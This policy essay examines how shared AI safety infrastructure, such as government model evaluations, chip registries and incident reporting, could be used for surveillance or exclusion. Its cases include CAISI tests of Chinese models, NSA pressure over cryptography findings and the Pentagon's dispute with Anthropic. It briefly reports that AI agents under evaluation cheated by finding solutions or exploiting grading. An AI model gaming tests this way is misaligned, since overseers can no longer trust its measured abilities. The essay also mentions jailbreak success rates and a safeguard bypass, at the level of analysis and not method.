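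CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies, which an agency set on disparaging Chinese AI could have left out. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt the developer recommended, which raised the scores by 5 to 10 percent. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model.

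Still, the eight-month figure depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. It fell well behind on three others, which cover hacking puzzles, abstract reasoning and porting software between programming languages. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks counted for 40 percent of the result.

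CAISI keeps the software test private so that developers cannot train their models on it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it. DeepSeek reported that V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for that comparison, and CAISI's advance commitment makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's.

The comparisons of safeguards are harder to interpret. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards off, then switched the safeguards on to test the models' resistance to misuse. Each choice makes sense, since the first shows the most a model can do and the second shows what the public gets. But no customer can buy an American model with both sets of scores. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers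 might add to their online services.

DeepSeek's researchers had described the effect of such filters in *Nature* two weeks before CAISI's first report. They rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as an older OpenAI model, and much better with an external risk control system. CAISI's test is more realistic for someone who downloads the model, because a criminal would leave the filters out, but it may overstate the danger for someone who uses DeepSeek's website.

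American models can have this weakness too. When researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, tried to jailbreak R1 in January 2025, all 50 of their harmful prompts worked. In the same test, 96 percent of the prompts worked on Meta's Llama 3.1. Both are open-weight models, whose developers have less control over how people use them.

AI agents can also cheat on tests. CAISI searched its own records and found cases in which models had found the solutions or exploited the way the test was graded. Such cheating makes small differences between models less reliable, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94 percent versus 8 percent.

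### Whether publishing them served rivalry

The 2025 release openly served the rivalry with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said American AI "dominates", and described relying on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models in particular. The release also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, a concern about market share as well as security.

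Eric Hartford, an independent American developer of open models, called the report a political attack presented as science. He objected that readers could easily think it had found spyware or hidden data transfers in DeepSeek's models, when it had found neither. The criticism is fair as applied to Lutnick's presentation but less fair as applied to the tests, which measured how easily attackers could misuse or hijack the models.

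Part of the evaluation covered a political subject. CAISI measured how often models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Censorship matters to users, and CAISI can measure it, but a neutral international body would also have to check whether models repeat other governments' claims, including those of the United States.

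CAISI published its later evaluations without quotations from politicians. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most neutral in tone. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes warned that the simulation had no active defenders and that their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark. Lutnick nevertheless used the results to declare American dominance in AI.

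Even accurate measurements can serve a rivalry, because a government can choose whose models to examine in public and how to announce the results. Better evaluation methods would not fix this, but it would help if the same institute published comparable reports on American models, or if several countries' institutes had to agree on the text, as the British and American institutes did for Kimi K3.

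### The weaknesses in cryptography

Tests of American models produced much more sensitive findings in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards that NIST had approved to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

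The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked for more than a report. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company stopped. The joint statement announced restrictions on access to the findings but no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

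The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. It was unclear whether these requirements would become formal rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would continue the work anyway, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

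The NSA has a good defensive reason to want early warning. If China stole the findings, it could attack systems that nobody had yet repaired, and replacing encryption takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Until systems are repaired, anyone who knows the weakness may be able to exploit it, so an agency that learns of it first can warn its own side and possibly read other countries' messages.

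There is no public evidence that the NSA has used these findings for spying. On 2 December it publicly urged organisations to move to the newer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Foreign governments still have reason to worry. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Hackers used that tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain.

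Access to findings like these would produce a panopticon effect even if no government saw a foreign model, because the whole world uses the same encryption. The Treasury needed SWIFT's records to follow foreign payments, but a flaw in common encryption might let an agency read messages that never pass through an American company. For each user, the effect would last only until they replaced the weak encryption.

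The government may already be doing more than giving advice. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or say what legal power the government used. If he is right, the institute in the earlier example would no longer leave step 4 to the company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

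The US government has also used a security label, "supply-chain risk", against Anthropic, an American AI company, in a contract dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025 that barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

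Within a week Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. These laws let officials exclude a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. The judge noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

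In court, the government defended a much narrower restriction than it had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Justice Department lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software. A cautious company might still obey the broader announcement, as with the Treasury's October warning about Iran.

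Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals.

| Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked the designation in March 2026 and found it unlawful in August |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

The judge in San Francisco called the government's record "slim". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the August ruling found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The wording of the two laws may also have mattered. The first law defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers sabotage by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company.

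The government argues that the military cannot rely on a model whose maker might change it or limit its use. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both later ruled for the government, while the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems.

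On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice the law requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

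The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in software it can depend on, but it could have protected that interest by ending the contract and buying from someone else. It is hard to believe that safety was the main reason for calling Claude a security risk, because days earlier Hegseth had been demanding permission to use it for more purposes. The government can answer that Anthropic's refusal showed it to be an unreliable supplier, but by that reasoning almost any company that insists on limits could count as a security risk.

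The judges' argument about unpredictability applies to every large AI model, including those the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors. A comparative evaluation could have shown whether Claude was less predictable than the others, but the designation did not depend on one. That autumn, while the designation was still in force, the government was relying on Anthropic to tell it about weaknesses in the encryption that protects the country's systems.

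## Would shared AI safety infrastructure be used the same way?

The financial cases suggest a pessimistic forecast for shared AI safety systems, which rests on five premises.

1. The system will have a hub.
2. Some state will have authority over the hub.
3. The information in the hub, or access to it, will be valuable.
4. That state will have the legal means to exploit the hub, and the will to do so.
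5. Other countries will find it costly to leave.

If all five premises are true, the state will probably use the system to watch its rivals or shut them out. Surveillance can work for a while even if the fifth premise is false, because countries that don't know they're being watched have no reason to leave.

The five premises are not independent, because a state with authority over something valuable has a reason to create whatever legal powers it lacks, as the United States did after September 2001. If they were independent and each were 80 percent likely, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The premises fit a compute registry much better than they fit evaluations.

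### Whether there would be a hub

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites earlier work that calls computing power unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect and count it, sellers can withhold it, and very few companies produce it. The same features would also make a registry easy to weaponize.

To avoid a central list, each government could keep its own list of chips and answer inspectors' questions. Inspectors would still have to compare those lists with the serial numbers of all the chips ever made. Only a few manufacturers have those numbers, so their records would become the hub.

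Evaluations look less centralized, since any institute can copy a published test and run it on an open-weight model. But companies with closed models would rather give an unreleased model to one trusted institute than to ten, because each extra tester takes up staff time and might leak something. If other countries accept that institute's results, it becomes a hub for much the same reasons as SWIFT did. The American institute has a head start, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give it access to their models before release.

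### Who would have authority over it

The US government could order Nvidia to hand over its sales records or to stop reporting to an international registry, and the Chinese government could do the same with Chinese chipmakers. A treaty could put the registry in a neutral country and protect it from subpoenas by giving it legal immunities like those of the Bank for International Settlements. But in 2018 SWIFT gave in to the US government, which had no authority over it, because SWIFT's members needed dollar accounts. A registry in Geneva could be pressured in a similar way, since it would need banks and software, and its staff would need credit cards, which judges of the International Criminal Court have lost.

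With evaluations, authority over the developer matters more than authority over the tester. An institute in Nairobi could be legally independent and still depend on a company in San Francisco for early access to a model. The US government could tell the company to refuse access.

### When losing access would hurt

The information in both systems is clearly valuable. A registry would show where a rival keeps its computing power, and evaluators hold working jailbreaks and attacks. Access is less obviously valuable. A bank that loses dollar clearing cannot make dollar payments, but a developer that loses access to an evaluation can keep selling its model unless someone insists on a passing result.

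In Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion, a state can demand at most what the other side would lose by refusing. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year.

| What depends on a passing result | Earnings without a pass | Most the tester's government can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Sales in a few countries | 85 | 15 |
| Those sales and the purchase of advanced chips | 30 | 70 |

These numbers are invented, but the same test applies in every row. The power comes from the rule somebody has attached to it.

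A bad test result, or a refusal to test, would probably frighten customers less than the Financial Action Task Force's grey list frightens banks. Banks drop customers in listed countries without being ordered to because regulators punish banks for handling dirty money, but companies seldom face punishment for using a model that failed a test. Downloads of DeepSeek's models soared in 2025 even after R1 had failed Cisco's jailbreak test, though this is weak evidence because most of those users had probably never heard of the test. Insurers and government buyers might take the results more seriously.

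A registry of chip owners would be closer to a chokepoint from the start. Removal from it would harm an owner only if sellers were barred from supplying unlisted owners, but a registry built to enforce export controls would probably have that rule.

### The order of June 2026

The United States has already used its legal powers to cut foreigners off from AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

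Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Reports traced the order to the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. If the reports are right, the kind of finding evaluators produce led to a cut-off that also affected users in allied countries.

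Woodward and Rogoyski call the order "a chokepoint being closed", which stretches the theory a little. Banks need SWIFT to reach each other, but Fable's users do not need Fable for that, so losing it is closer to losing a supplier, which is usually easier to replace. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Foreigners' use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the order targeted the models themselves, although the Commerce Department itself holds that potential access to controlled information does not amount to releasing it. Anthropic complied long before a court could have settled the question, so a government can evidently close a chokepoint before it is clear whether it has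 the power to do so.

The government appears to have acted to prevent misuse, not to gain leverage over allies, and it relaxed the order within three weeks. But customers who lose a service have little reason to care about the motive, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Motives can also change quickly. Farrell told Krugman (2026), in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that the FBI tried to subpoena SWIFT's data before 2001 and that SWIFT asked friends in the US Treasury for help. At the time, the Treasury saw protecting the financial system from the security agencies as part of its job. After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury itself demanded the data. A science or commerce ministry that shields an AI registry from its own country's spies could reverse its position just as fast.

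### What it would cost to leave

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that chokepoint power depends on switching costs, stockpiles and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as market share. By that standard, a registry tied to American chips would be hard for most countries to leave. They could keep their existing chips, but these would soon be out of date. China could leave more easily because it makes its own chips, though these are slower.

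A country can found its own testing institute fairly cheaply, but it will still have trouble seeing unreleased foreign models. It would therefore give up early warning, which it may value more than the tests.

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent for countries leaving infrastructure that another state controls. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies never fully believe assurances about a service that one state controls. But the alternatives took a long time to build, with Galileo offering its first services only in 2016. Phones now commonly use several of these systems together, so countries gained protection against being denied GPS without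 giving it up.

A backup for AI services might be affordable too. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites a McKinsey estimate that local services cost 10 to 30 percent more. Open-weight Chinese models are another backup, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. However, Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next generation.

### Whether the fear of catastrophe makes safety different

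Many people hope that AI safety will avoid this pattern because every country would suffer from an AI disaster. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) describes AI safety as one of the few areas where Britain and China could usefully cooperate. In finance, the United States does not directly endanger itself when it cuts an Iranian bank off from dollars, but if it kept Chinese developers from using good safety tests, their models might become more dangerous to Americans.

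That gives governments a reason to share testing methods, as they have shared bank capital rules. It is a poor reason to expect restraint over chips, because a government that regards its rival's AI as the main danger will see denying that rival chips as a safety measure. Nor does a shared interest prevent surveillance. Europe and the United States both wanted to stop terrorism, which helped persuade Europe to accept the US Treasury's access to SWIFT records.

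Fear of catastrophe has not produced much cooperation so far. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, governments would design the system in a hurry. The United States built its financial surveillance programme in a hurry after a crisis, and the safeguards that Europe negotiated came nine years later.

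Farrell and Newman, who developed the theory of weaponized interdependence, are also worried about how governments now think. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) summarises an article they wrote with Yeling Tan for *Foreign Affairs*. The article describes a "chokepoint view", in which each great power tries to control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to its adversaries. One such chokepoint is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. American pressure has kept those machines out of China, which has made it harder for China to catch up in AI.

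Each such move makes other countries feel less safe, and they respond in kind. This is the security dilemma from the study of arms races, and it resembles the spiral of fragmentation in Clayton and colleagues' model. Farrell adds that the Biden administration often tried to use chokepoints for good and had trouble seeing that others might doubt their legitimacy. People who want a chip registry for safety could easily make the same mistake. The three write about supply chains, but their argument applies almost unchanged to a registry, because China would have to judge the registry by what the United States could do with it.

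In April 2025, Farrell and Newman warned technology companies, including OpenAI, that the companies were becoming entangled in geopolitics. Neither they nor the institutes that test their models can count on governments to treat them as bystanders.

### How inspectors in Iraq became a source of intelligence

Weapons inspections are a closer precedent for AI safety than payments are, because their purpose was also to prevent a disaster. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts and equipment, including a U-2 spy plane from the United States.

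Iraq hid weapons and documents, and the units that moved them were often the ones that guarded Saddam Hussein. To find the weapons, inspectors began listening to those units' communications, which required help from American and other intelligence services. The same recordings could help someone who wanted to bomb or overthrow the government.

In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military for about three years without telling the commission.

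By then the inspectors had left. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the newspaper reports gave it evidence. But the spying cannot fully explain why inspections stopped, since Iraq had obstructed them from the beginning and had stopped cooperating before the reports appeared.

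The Security Council had legal authority over UNSCOM, but the United States gained access through the staff and equipment it lent. This is a serious problem for AI evaluations because few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them work for American companies or for the American and British governments. UNSCOM's successor paid its own staff and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any in return. An international AI testing body could copy both rules, although it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

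### The test-ban network

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a better record. Most of its 321 planned stations around the world now work. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles, and send their readings to a centre in Vienna. The centre shares the raw data and its analysis with every country that has signed the treaty. Governments, rather than the centre, decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

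The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty has never entered into force. It cannot until several more countries, including the United States and China, ratify it.

A state would gain little by weaponizing this network. Every member gets the same data, no trade depends on access, and the readings contain little information about anything except explosions, earthquakes and similar events. A host country can still switch off a station. Several Russian stations stopped sending radiation data after an accident at a missile test site in August 2019, but stations in other countries kept working.

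AI has no equally convenient signal. Data centres use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect, but neither shows what a model can do. Members could share a registry's totals as freely as earthquake readings, but sharing a working method of breaking into a bank would be unsafe.

### Which safeguards would hold

Having several hosts protects access better than it protects secrets. If Singapore and Switzerland both hold complete copies of a registry, a user excluded by one can still use the other. But either host's government can read everything, just as the United States could once read European payment messages from SWIFT's copy in Virginia. Users could also lose access to both copies if the two hosts depend on the same government, as banks across Europe and Asia depend on Washington for dollars.

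Sharing the data with all members removes the advantage of whoever sees them first. This worked for the test ban, but finance has no real equivalent, since the Treasury gives Europe leads from SWIFT's records but not the records themselves. Sharing everything in a chip registry would also reveal to thieves and military planners where the chips are. Members might instead share only the number of chips in each country.

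Minimal disclosure goes further and keeps most of the information out of the hub. A chip owner could list its chips and give inspectors only a short code computed from the list, which would change if anyone altered the list. If inspectors then asked about 60 of 100,000 chips, the owner would reveal only those entries, 0.06 percent of the total, with a mathematical proof that they were on the original list.

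Experience in finance supports this kind of safeguard, because nobody can subpoena data that the operator does not have. Once SWIFT stopped keeping European messages in Virginia, the Treasury needed a treaty to see them. But a system can later require more disclosure, as SWIFT did when it introduced a message format that made banks name their customers.

For evaluations, minimal disclosure would mean publishing scores but giving jailbreaks only to the developer that has to fix them. This would work for most findings, but it would not have worked for the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found, because many other organisations had to repair their systems.

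Under split custody, the registry would hold the full list in encrypted form, and several countries would hold shares of the key. Suppose any four of six shares can open the list. If the United States and its allies hold three shares and China and its partners hold the other three, neither side can open the list alone, but either can keep it closed by withholding all three of its shares. A country that was cheating could therefore ask others on its side to stall an inspection.

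Who holds the shares of the key matters more than how many shares there are. Splitting it among six close allies would offer little protection, since allies may act together, as the United States, the EU and Britain did against Russia in 2022. SWIFT's overseers inside the Treasury are a weaker form of split custody, since they can stop only the searches they see.

Voting rules could protect members from exclusion if expelling one required the consent of its friends as well as its rivals. Requiring consensus probably helped keep Russia off the Financial Action Task Force's black list, but it did not stop Russia from losing its seat. No voting rule could protect the International Criminal Court from a government that acted through the court's suppliers. Governments can also change a rule that gets in their way, as the EU did when it made its freeze on Russia's reserves open-ended.

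A veto would also protect members that cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by separating inspection from punishment. If one member asks for a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Suspending a member's rights takes a separate vote, as when members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. An AI agreement could likewise make inspections easy to start and members hard to exclude. Even so, the inspections may go unused, since the convention's members went decades without requesting a surprise inspection.

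Of these safeguards, keeping data out of the hub seems the most likely to survive a change of government, because it does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. A voting rule is the easiest to get around. None of these safeguards would stop a government from refusing to sell chips.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement on AI safety during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he set out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

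- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He did not say who would receive the incident reports, which countries would join or whether anyone could exclude a member.

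Although Britain would have authority over the institute, most of the models the institute would want to test are under US authority. The June order's wording covered any foreign person, including British government testers, unless they were among the partners exempted later. The institute would be in a weak position as an honest broker because its access to models would depend on one of the parties.

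As it stands, the Compact has more potential for surveillance than for exclusion. Developers would not need a pass to sell their models, so they could leave and keep selling. But an incident report filed promptly might describe a flaw that has not been fixed, and whoever read it first could exploit it. It would probably be safest to send the details only to those who can fix the flaw, and tell everyone else only that an incident had occurred. The risk of exclusion would grow if G20 countries later required an independent check before a model could be sold. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, so such a law could follow.

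The plan may not get that far. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. A smaller "coalition of the willing" would be easier to assemble, but China would see a system without it as another Western chokepoint.

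### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI made its proposal on the same day as Burnham. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

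The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

A lower score means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7.

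Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 900 for each. If one company divides the text into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their models score 0.75 and 0.60 per token. Lower scores are better, so only the second model would cross a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI does say that the limits would use other measurements as well.

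Companies' models would also have to be tested on the same text. If the text is public, a company can train its model on it and distort the score. If the text is secret, someone has to keep it, and that keeper must either receive the company's unreleased model or give the company the text. A simple shared measure could therefore create a hub that OpenAI has not described.

The information would be valuable too. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A government that saw every company's scores before release would know how fast each was advancing.

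A passing result would matter a great deal under these limits, unlike under the Manchester Compact. Whoever judged a company's safeguards could delay its next model, and a government with influence over the judges could delay a foreign rival's model. OpenAI has not said who would judge, where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Governments are unlikely to leave those decisions to the companies for long, because, as Altman and Brockman write, countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.
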